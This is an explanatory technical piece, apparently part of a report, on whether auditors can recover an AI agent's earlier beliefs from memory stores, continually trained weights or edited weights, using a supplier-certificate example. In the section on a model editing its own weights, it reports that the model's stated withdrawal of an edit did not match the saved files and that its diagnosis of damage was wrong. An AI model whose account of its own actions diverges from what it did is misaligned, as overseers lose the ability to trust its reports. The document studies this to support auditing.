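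The StateMemBench benchmark contains 234 invented scenarios and records whether each wrong answer was the outdated value or something else. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 14.9% right when it read the full conversation and 36.3% with StateMem, a system from the same researchers. StateMem marks replaced entries and flags whatever depended on them, much as a truth maintenance system does. The researchers designed StateMem and the benchmark around the same kinds of error, so the difference probably overstates StateMem's benefit. Even with StateMem, the model gave the outdated or otherwise misleading answer 49.1% of the time.

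StateMem keeps replaced entries for auditing but never shows them to the model. An engineer could find "certificate valid" in the store, but the agent couldn't use it to answer the auditor.

Some beliefs never have an entry. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) studies conclusions that follow from several records but appear in none of them. In one example, an employee's travel record lists three trips. When the employee replaces a foreign hotel booking with a domestic one, the number of trips abroad falls from three to two, although the new booking doesn't mention that number. "Supplier may be paid" could be a conclusion of this kind, drawn from the certificate, the delivery note and the firm's payment rules.

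Four memory systems correctly answered between 30% and 48% of questions about earlier beliefs, using GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off. A plain keyword search of the original records reached 58%, and the same model reached 96% when given exactly the right records. The systems often had the facts they needed but didn't retrieve them together. They were also bad at keeping rules. Mem0 returned only 17% of them when asked directly. Without the payment rules of 5 March, nobody can work out whether the agent should have concluded that it could pay.

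Gao and colleagues also repeated some questions as the history grew. The memory systems updated a previously correct answer 82.4% of the time when a new record contained the new answer, but 41.1% of the time when the answer changed only because something it depended on had changed.

These questions were always about the situation at the time they were asked, so the results don't show whether a system could recover an earlier answer. But the benchmark computes its correct answers from a formal description of the events and can do so for any date, so testing past conclusions would require little more than new questions.

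### The case for deleting old entries

Old entries can make a model worse at recalling the current one. In one standard experiment, a model reads a series of values, each replacing the last, and must then give the latest. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that accuracy dropped as outdated values accumulated, and when there were many, models began to give values that had never appeared. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy falls by a roughly constant amount each time the number of old values doubles, even if the correct value comes right before the question.

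*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared how much old values interfere with recall of new ones and how much new values interfere with recall of old ones. In all 39 models, old values interfered more. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

Reading old entries also costs money. On LongMemEval, Islam and colleagues found that a model given the whole history in its context read about 108,000 tokens per question. A version of LEDGER that also searches the original messages needed about 1,100 tokens and was equally accurate, at 74.8%.

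But these are reasons to keep old entries out of the context window, which a system can do without deleting them from the store. In the paired test by Li and colleagues, deleting everything but the latest entry gave worse results than CALM's filter, even on questions about the present. BeliefMem, Liao and colleagues' system that stores rival explanations, leaves the original date on an old version. Ordinary searches favour recent entries and so rank it lower, but searches about the past can still find it.

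Old values can even improve answers about the present if the model sees them in order. Fan and colleagues gave models the transcript and told them to write out how each relevant value had changed, from the first to the current one, before answering. On StateMemBench, this raised scores by 15 to 32 points over ordinary notes of the same length, in every combination of six memory and search systems with two models. The note the model writes is also close to what an auditor would want to read.

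Deletion is the safer choice if the filter is poor and nobody will ask about the past. It can also be a legal duty. When a user asks LEDGER to forget something, it erases the past versions too and keeps only a marker that the entry existed. If the auditor asked about 5 March after such a deletion, LEDGER would not answer and would cite the deletion as the reason, so the auditor would at least know that a record was missing.

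## What continued training does to beliefs held in the weights

Suppose the purchasing firm keeps an external memory and also fine-tunes its agent's model every night on that day's notes, a form of continual learning. The model learns "certificate valid" on 2 March and "certificate revoked" on 10 March. If the training worked, the model will answer "revoked" when the auditor asks about the certificate on 15 April without giving it any documents. Unlike a memory store, which could have kept the old entry next to the new one, the weights do not contain separate entries.

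### How a training step replaces the old weights

In each training step, the software shows the model some text and computes the loss *L*, which is higher the less probable the model found the words that actually came next. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. The list of these numbers is the gradient, ∇*L*. Finally, the software moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

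θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇*L*(θₜ),

where θₜ stands for all the weights before the step and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Continued training overwrites the old weights with new ones. If a weight goes from 0.0312 to 0.0309, the new number doesn't show what the old one was, when it changed or which text changed it. An engineer can't simply run the update formula backwards, because computing the gradient requires the old weights. With an earlier checkpoint and the training data in the right order, the engineer could repeat the training, but the result would be a reconstruction of the old weights.

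The weights also don't store facts separately. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per weight. Even a short fact about a certificate therefore needs many weights, and each of those weights also helps to store other facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on 20 facts, one after another. When the researchers test the model without the facts in its prompt, anything it retains about the first fact must come from its current weights, which the later training has changed.

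### Catastrophic forgetting

Because a network stores different facts in the same weights, learning one thing can destroy another. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and the second round of training ruined its performance on the first task. Marek and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model with 2 million weights that learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

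Forgetting also occurs in much larger models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that teaching a model single facts by ordinary fine-tuning sharply lowered its scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

A model can forget things that the new data never mentions. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the weights a model uses to score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's update by a measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant ε, so a weight with tiny gradients can still get large updates. Raising ε for the output embeddings alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Correcting the output embeddings after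 training recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent this damage during training.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found less reason for concern than earlier work had suggested. It continued the training of six models on text from after each model's original cutoff date. Older experiments usually switched to completely different data, whereas new web pages repeat much of what the old ones said. That repetition should help a model retain facts that are still true, but it would do less to preserve an outdated claim about a supplier's certificate, which new pages are unlikely to repeat.

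### Replay

The most practical remedy for large models, according to the survey of methods in *MSSR* (2026), is to mix old data into the new training. Marek and colleagues write the combined loss as

*L*ₜₒₜₐₗ = *L*ₙₑ𝓌 + λ *L*ᵣₑₚₗₐᵧ,

where λ sets how much the old data counts. Developers often don't have the original data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training starts and let it write text freely. While the model learns the new material, a penalty keeps its predictions on this text close to those of the frozen copy.

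Replaying self-generated text eliminated the forgetting in the four-task experiment. It also eliminated almost all the forgetting when the researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write code in Verilog, a language for designing chips. They measured forgetting by the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

However, replay doesn't increase how much a model can store. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, even with the penalty. Larger models and models trained on less text had enough capacity for both.

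### Elastic weight consolidation and adapters

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects the weights directly. After the model has learned the old task, the software saves its weights θ* and estimates how much each one matters. It then trains on the new task with an added penalty:

*L*(θ) = *L*ₙₑ𝓌(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

*F*ᵢ is the Fisher information of weight *i*, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's predictions on the old task. If one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another, it can move only a tenth as far for the same penalty. The model therefore learns the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one. *MSSR* notes that importance is hard to estimate reliably for billions of weights.

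Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition, called an adapter. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a frozen weight matrix *W*, giving *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain less than 1% as many numbers as *W*.

An adapter doesn't reliably prevent forgetting while it is switched on. When Marek and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with a LoRA adapter than with ordinary fine-tuning. But removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. If the purchasing firm trained a new adapter each night, froze it and never merged it into the main weights, an engineer could recover the model as it was on 5 March by loading only the adapters that existed then. The firm would have to keep every adapter, and the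 engineer couldn't tell from the adapters which beliefs they had changed.

### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine extra weights with a form of replay. In their design, some blocks of the model change often and others rarely. Before a fast-changing block receives an update, the model goes through a "sleep" phase, in which it takes in no outside data:

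1. The software computes the new weights for the fast block but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. The model as it was before the update acts as a teacher. The student is the model with the update and the new expert, and the software trains only the expert, so that the student's outputs match the teacher's.
3. It applies the update, clears any experts that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block, and switches on the new one in the slower block.

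The software also rewards the student for completing the teacher's texts with the same meaning and similar wording.

A "dreaming" stage follows, in which the model writes its own practice data and trains on it. This builds on SEAL, the system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, designed to let a model write its own fine-tuning data. Behrouz and colleagues tested how well models could answer questions about passages they had trained on but could no longer see:

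| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, so this test is weak evidence about whether sleep protects older knowledge. In a more informative translation test, models learned two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models that relied on their context alone lost most of what they had gained, and fine-tuned models badly forgot at least one language. A model with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. On three text-classification datasets, consolidation also beat elastic weight consolidation. All these models are small by current standards.

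The main experiments add skills and facts but never replace a fact with a newer one. In the certificate case, sleep might work against the correction. If the fast block had learned "valid" on 2 March, the teacher would still give that answer just before the 10 March update. Sleep would then train the slower block to preserve the belief that the update was meant to remove.

### What happens to a belief that should disappear

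All of these methods protect old knowledge that someone still wants, but the developer wants the model to stop giving a superseded belief as its answer. The model's answer will be "valid" if the method protects the old belief about the certificate too well, and "revoked" if the update succeeds. Neither answer shows that the model's belief changed on 10 March.

During training, self-generated replay uses an earlier state of the model as a source of text, elastic weight consolidation uses it as a set of reference weights, and sleep uses it as a teacher. The firm therefore has the checkpoint that the auditor will later want while the training runs. None of the methods needs it after the update, and deleting it saves space.

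*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) offers the most direct evidence of what happens to superseded facts. The researchers collected 5,324 facts that changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached a football club, and continued training Google's Gemma-2-9B on them. One part of the training data consisted of questions that mentioned no year and had recent answers. The other part, used as replay, consisted of questions that covered the whole history and named the year each time.

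This training strengthened the model's knowledge of the past for the facts it covered. For changing facts that never appeared in the replay, the model now got wrong about 25% of the questions about past years that it had originally answered correctly. Its knowledge of facts from other sources didn't decline. A standard test for forgetting would probably have missed the loss, because the loss was concentrated in answers that had been correct only for an earlier period.

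### Training on facts with dates attached

The results for the facts in the replay show that a model can learn former answers along with current ones, as long as its training data includes dates. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple method of training a model on each text together with its date. The model then memorized more facts from the training period, and the researchers could update it with new data without retraining it from scratch.

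Even without special training, models learn something about when facts were true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether 18 models assigned higher probability to correct dated statements than to incorrect ones. The five best did so 72% to 83% of the time. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads, small components of the model, that matter especially for recalling such facts. Disabling these "temporal heads" made models worse at recalling facts from particular years but left their other abilities intact.

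Targeted training can make a model much better at remembering old facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) treats an old fact as the right answer for its period. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a correction so that the model doesn't just learn differences in style. On questions that named the earlier period, the score rose from 0.782 to 0.954. Knowledge editing, which changes a few weights directly, reached at most 0.303. The model remembered the old facts because its developers deliberately taught them, by including questions about them in the training data.

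These are exceptions to the rule that training erases superseded facts, but most of them teach the model when a fact was true (valid time), not when the model believed it (transaction time), which is what an auditor needs to know. If the purchasing agent's model were trained this way on everything known by April, it would correctly report that the certificate was already revoked on 5 March, but not that the model believed the certificate was valid that day. A developer could add sentences like "until 10 March this system believed the certificate was valid" to the training data, but the model would then have learned a statement about its past, which could be wrong or get lost in later training like any other fact.

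*TiMoE* (2025) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It divides the training text by period and trains a separate model, or expert, on each part. When a question has a date attached, the system combines only the experts from periods up to that date. If one period ended on 5 March, the system would answer a question with that date from text written by then, so its experts could not have learned of the revocation from their training. The purchasing agent may not have learned the same things by that day, however, and the periods would have to be very short to separate 5 March from 10 March.

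### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that a model can improve itself without gradients. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. At each turn, the model wrote a short rationale and chose one action. It could run code that read or replaced weights, answer practice problems with and without its edit, or inspect its internal states. Each session allowed up to 200 code runs and 20 runs of the model being edited, and the software blocked attempts at ordinary training.

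In the main series of sessions, the software tested each proposed edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit came from the eighth session and added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. It raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each.

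The model probably improved mainly by finishing more of its answers, since the share that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Every session started from the original weights, so the eighth edit didn't build on the earlier ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model improving itself over repeated rounds.

The procedure leaves a much better record than ordinary training. It keeps the code that made each change, a copy of the changed weights, the model's rationale at each turn and the results of its tests. The original weights remain untouched, so an edit can be "taken back like a commit", as Fan and colleagues put it. But the record doesn't show which beliefs changed when the weights did. Adding 0.5 in 48 layers could affect any answer the model gives, and the researchers tested this edit only on mathematics.

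The model's explanations were less reliable than the saved edits. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any of the test problems. The model found the damaged matrix, but it concluded that the damage was widespread and changed 19 other matrices too. Its repair raised accuracy to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. They could test this because they had the exact edit and didn't have to rely on the model's diagnosis.

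At the end of an earlier session, the model said it was withdrawing its edit to ten matrices, and its last message included the code to remove it. The software didn't run code from the last message in that session, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues counted the session as a withdrawal because that was the model's stated decision. An auditor who relied on the model's statement would have been wrong about what the saved files contained.

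### How often released models change

Most products don't yet learn by updating their weights after release. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the work by Behrouz and colleagues, still described deployed models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Companies can instead let agents learn through external memory. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "dreaming" to mean Claude organizing its memory and correcting mistakes, whereas Google's framework uses the term for a process that trains the weights.

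At least one company, Cursor, is a clear exception. It makes a code editor with built-in AI and retrains its Composer model on user interactions. It turns billions of tokens from these interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

These rewards reflect how users respond to the model's work, so a belief can change without anyone choosing to change it. If the purchasing agent had used a model like this, "the model of 5 March" could refer to several sets of weights. The auditor would need the time of the payment and a log of which checkpoint was running then.

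## Editing single facts, and what remains of the old ones

Continued training can change beliefs that nobody meant to change. Knowledge editing is more selective, in that a developer changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one chosen fact. Suppose the purchasing firm edits its agent's model on 10 March, replacing "certificate valid" with "certificate revoked". The model will then answer "revoked" when the auditor asks in April. Researchers can often get an edited model to give its old answer again, but whether that would work for the belief of 5 March depends largely on how the model acquired that belief.

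### Treating a layer as a lookup table

The usual approach, "locate-then-edit", starts by finding the weights that matter most for a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal states. They then added noise to the subject's name and restored the saved states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points.

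Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix in such a block, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k* that represents the subject is the key, and the product *Wk* is the value, which carries information about the subject. (Attention layers have keys and values too, but those are different vectors.)

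Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. The software runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that reach *W*. The average is the key *k*₁.
2. It searches for a value *v* that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. It replaces *W* with a new matrix *W*′ that returns *v* for the key *k*₁.

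The new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁).

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. *C* summarizes which directions other keys use, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by *k*₁ gives *W*′*k*₁ = *v*, so the edited fact gets exactly the new value. But the value for any other key *k*₂ changes too, by

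(*v* − *Wk*₁) · (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₂) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁).

### An example with two suppliers

Values in a real model are long vectors, but in this example a value is a single number, with 1 for "certificate valid" and −1 for "certificate revoked". The first supplier has the key *k*₁ = (1, 0), and a second supplier has the key *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If *W* = (1, 0.5), both suppliers have the value 1, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

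On 10 March the firm edits the first supplier's value to −1. Let *C* be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The change at *k*₁ is −2, and the new matrix is (1, 0.5) + (−2) × (1, 0) = (−1, 0.5). The second supplier's value is now 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. It has fallen by 1.2, which is 60% of the change at *k*₁, because the two keys overlap by 0.6. The model no longer gives a clear answer about the second supplier, although the firm meant to edit only the first.

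| | Weights | First supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Edit with *C* as the identity | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Edit that protects *k*₂ | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |

The last row uses the idea behind *AlphaEdit* (2024), which allows only changes at right angles to the keys it has to protect. In the example, the direction at right angles to *k*₂ is (0.8, −0.6). Adding −2.5 times this vector to the weights gives the first supplier the value −1 and leaves the second at 1. ROME would produce the same weights here if it computed *C* from these two keys.

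A matrix with two columns can handle only two keys without any interference between them. Real layers have thousands of columns but must handle far more keys than that. AlphaEdit can therefore protect only a sample of the model's knowledge, and ROME only reduces interference on average.

A third method, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference from ROME is that MEMIT finds the closest overall fit for the whole batch instead of requiring the exact new value.

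### Facts that don't follow the edit

The formula changes what the model retrieves for one subject. It doesn't account for what follows from the new fact, or even for the same fact in reverse. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

Researchers use two main kinds of test to check whether an edit carries over to related facts. Ripple-effect tests ask about facts that the edit implies, and multi-hop tests ask questions that combine the edited fact with others. For example, if an edit moves the capital of France to Lyon, the model should also change its answer about which city the French president works in. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which edits failed to carry over in this way.

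The purchasing agent could end up with a similar mixture. Its edited model completes "The supplier's certificate is" with "revoked". But when someone asks which suppliers have valid certificates, it may still name this one, and it may still say that the firm can pay it. The first answer comes from the beliefs of 10 March and the others from those of 5 March. This combination matches neither what the model believed before the edit nor what a well-informed person would believe after it. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have relabelled "supplier may be paid" because it had stored what that belief depended on, but the editing software has no record of these dependencies.

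The leftovers are sometimes evidence of the old belief, but an odd answer can also be a side effect of the edit, like the second supplier's drop to −0.2. An auditor needs a copy of the model from before the edit to tell the two apart.

### Damage to other facts

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, measured these side effects by making 2,000 edits in each of several models. The edits came from CounterFact, which pairs each true fact with a false replacement for the editor to insert. CounterFact also has questions about closely related facts that should stay the same. On those questions, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, GPT-2 XL's from 78.1% to 66.1%, and GPT-J's from 83.4% to 75.7%.

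AlphaEdit includes a proof that it leaves protected knowledge unchanged. But the proof covers only the sampled keys, which evidently didn't cover the related facts well. On a second dataset, where the unrelated questions have less to do with the edited facts, the scores didn't fall.

The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan tested up to 10,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit held steady to about 3,000 but got worse after about 5,000. Heavily edited models also did worse on general tests and refused unsafe requests less reliably.

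A single ROME edit can do more harm than a large batch of MEMIT edits. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. One ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5. In the worst case they list, it rose to over 21 million, which means the model had stopped working. A thousand MEMIT edits made at once raised it only to 17.9. In newer models, single ROME edits did little damage.

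Edits also damage earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the model gradually lost facts inserted by previous edits. It lost almost three times as many when edited with ROME as with MEMIT. A firm that corrects its model every week could therefore lose a correction made on 10 March, even if it never edits that fact again.

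### Edits that fade under later training

Most developers keep training a model after they edit it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the edits in 254 configurations. In one experiment, they used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2 and then trained the model on general reasoning questions. The success rate of the edits fell from 93.2% to about 51% when they trained only a small adapter, and to 24.4% when they trained all the weights.

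The results vary a lot, however. Further training of all of GPT-J's weights barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits, whose success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. A few edits that had failed at first worked after the training. A developer can only know whether an edit survived by testing the model again.

When an edit fades, the old answer doesn't necessarily come back. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to change 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and then trained the model on ordinary web text, excluding any that mentioned the facts. In one case, the original model's most likely answer to who developed Windows Mobile 6.5 was Microsoft, with a probability of 25.8%. After the edit it was Apple, with 99.2%. After two rounds of training it was Intel, with 24.7%, and neither Microsoft nor Apple was among the top three.

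The edited models usually switched to a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another company or another country. Unedited facts from the models' original training were much more stable.

If the auditor questioned such a model in April, it might give an answer that it didn't give before the edit or right after it. The answer would be fluent and plausible but worthless as evidence of what the model believed on 5 March.

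### One Mask and the case for suppression

In Wen and Zhang's experiment, the original answer rarely returned by itself during unrelated training. They conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous fact, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because a method designed to look for the old answer might still recover it.

Holmov and colleagues built such a method by training a single "mask" that sets some of the weights in the edited layer to zero. They used 3,000 models, each with one ROME edit, and trained the mask to make the models prefer their original answers while removing few weights and changing little else. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, it removed 10% of the layer's weights, and the model again preferred the original answer to the edited one in 82% of cases. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure was between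 68% and 82%.

The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't contain the individual answers. They must come from the weights that remain. This is the best argument that editing suppresses old facts instead of erasing them. The same argument applies to any recovery method that works on facts it wasn't trained on.

Holmov and colleagues also found that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL makes the edited layer's signal for the new answer about 35 times stronger than the normal signal for the original one. Later attention layers pick up this signal and suppress the original answer, while later feed-forward blocks behave much as before. Keeping the mask on during editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to need this mechanism.

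This would also explain why related facts don't change when a single fact is edited. If the old information is still there and the edit only overrides it for certain prompts, other prompts can still retrieve it.

### Removing the strongest components

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use a simpler method that needs no training. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple ones, ordered from strongest to weakest:

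*W*′ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

This is the singular value decomposition. A ROME edit also adds one simple matrix to *W*, usually a strong one, so it tends to end up in the first few terms. Youssef and colleagues delete those terms and keep the rest. They can do this without the original weights and without knowing which fact the developer edited.

In 310 tests per model, the next token matched the original model's in up to 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. These rates are for the best number of deleted terms, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the outputs with the original ones. An auditor without the original model would have to guess the number, and a bad guess could greatly lower the match rate, which was 5% for Llama 3 when only one term was deleted.

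AlphaEdit's changes are less prominent, so the software had to delete far more terms. The best result for Llama 3 was 64%, with 2,162 terms deleted. These methods also act on every edit in a matrix at once, even if the auditor cares about only one. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) trains the software to shrink only some entries of the strongest components, so that it can reverse chosen edits and keep the others.

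### MEMENTO

The most recent method leaves the edited weights unchanged. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEMENTO, which places a learned prefix before the question. The prefix is 16 vectors that the model processes like tokens, although they don't correspond to words. MEMENTO trains these vectors on 1,000 edited facts with four aims: to make the original answer more likely, to make it more likely than the edited one, to preserve the model's behaviour on unrelated text, and to match the pre-edit model's predictions.

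Baser and colleagues tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts, using five editing methods and three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B). On average, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's in 80.07% of cases. One Mask reached about 73% in the same tests. A prefix trained on one editing method still worked in about 79% of cases on models edited with another, so an auditor might not need to know which method the developer used.

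They also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text, which recovered 49.0% of the original top answers. Anyone could type this prefix into a chat window, but finding it still requires access to the model's weights.

| Method | What it changes | Original top answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One Mask | Sets 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited layer's weights to zero | 60–78%, depending on model and editing method |
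| Youssef and colleagues | Deletes the strongest components of the edited matrix | 63–94% for ROME, depending on model |
| MEMENTO, learned vectors | Adds 16 vectors before the question | 80.07% on average |
| MEMENTO, text | Adds 16 text tokens before the question | 49.0% on average |

The first two rows come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

### What the recovery rates leave open

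A recovery rate of 80% doesn't mean that an auditor could recover 80% of a model's old beliefs.

Baser and colleagues trained the MEMENTO prefix using the model from before the edits, but an auditor who has that model can simply ask it for the original answers. Without the comparison to that model, recovery from MEMIT edits was still between 75.5% and 82.5%, but the prefix did more harm to general language ability, multiplying GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 7.3 instead of 1.7. The training also requires edited facts whose original answers are known. An auditor without the original model could make some practice edits to get these, but couldn't check which of the final answers were right.

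Reversing an edit can restore a model's old top answer without recovering a fact. Before any editing, the three models answered only 21.7%, 33.0% and 52.8% of the prompts correctly, according to a language model that Baser and colleagues used as a judge. Many of the "recovered" answers must therefore be false or not answers at all. In one example from Youssef and colleagues, the original GPT-2 XL continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US on". The edit changed this to "MTV", and the reversal restored the DVD answer. That counts as a success, but it doesn't show that the model ever had a belief about which network broadcast the programme.

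The more serious problem is that an auditor does want to recover false beliefs, such as "certificate valid" on 5 March, but the prefix is trained only to bring out true answers in place of false ones, because every edit in CounterFact replaces a true answer with a false one. The prefix may be learning to undo edits, or it may be learning to make the model answer factual questions better.

There is good evidence that at least some of the prefixes' effect comes from drawing out facts that models know but don't normally give. When Baser and colleagues used the prefixes on unedited models, the average share of correct answers rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. No edit had suppressed anything in those models, so the improvement could not have come from undoing one.

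The purchasing agent's case is reversed, because the old belief was false and the edit corrected it. A prefix that favours true answers might strengthen "revoked" instead of bringing back "valid". It could also make the original model look better informed than it was. If the auditor applied it to the model of 5 March and got a correct answer, that wouldn't show that the model would have given that answer at the time. None of these recovery experiments tests edits that correct a false belief, which are the edits a developer has most reason to make.

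Confidence in the recovered answer also differs from the original. With the MEMENTO prefix, the edited models gave the original answer a higher probability on average than the unedited models had.

All the models in these experiments are also small, with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make the old answers easier to recover, but nobody has shown this.

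### Why the origin of the belief matters

The facts in these tests, such as which company made a well-known product, appear many times in a model's original training data. The model probably stores them in several places, so an edit to one layer leaves other copies intact. By contrast, the model may have learned about a supplier's certificate from a single note or from an earlier edit.

If the old belief came from an earlier ROME edit, the formula implies that a new edit with the same key and the same *C* leaves the weights exactly as they would have been without the earlier one. Suppose the model had no view about the first supplier's certificate, so that *W* = (0, 0.5). On 2 March the firm edits in "valid", which gives (1, 0.5). On 10 March it edits in "revoked", which gives (−1, 0.5). A single edit from no view to "revoked" would also have given (−1, 0.5).

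No mask or prefix can recover the belief of 5 March from those weights, because the weights are the same whether or not the model ever held that belief. In practice, the random texts used to compute the key could make the two keys slightly different, so faint traces might remain, but the old value would be gone from the layer. "Suppressed" fairly describes what happens to widely known facts, but a belief that existed only as an edit can be erased.

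The developer can avoid this loss by saving each edit, which takes little storage. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, but a ROME edit is the product of two vectors with 8,000 numbers between them. The auditor can subtract the saved edit from *W*′ to restore *W*, apart from tiny rounding errors, as long as they also undo any later changes to the same weights. If the developer also logs the date of each edit, the auditor can rebuild the model of 5 March and question it directly.

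Without the saved edits or an old checkpoint, the auditor may recover an old answer but can't tell from the weights when the model stopped giving it or what it was based on. If MEMENTO worked as well on the firm's model as on the three in the study, about one in five recovered answers would still differ from the model's original answer, and nothing would mark which ones.

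## Whether a model can report what it used to believe

The auditor could ask the agent on 15 April, "Did you believe the certificate was valid when you paid?" instead of searching memory stores or weights. By then the agent has read the revocation notice. Psychologists have studied people in this position for half a century and found that they answer such questions poorly.

### Hindsight in people

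In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group wasn't told how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as fact. Everyone then judged how likely each of the four endings had been. The group that wasn't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while the group told that the British had won put it at about 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and the effect persisted.

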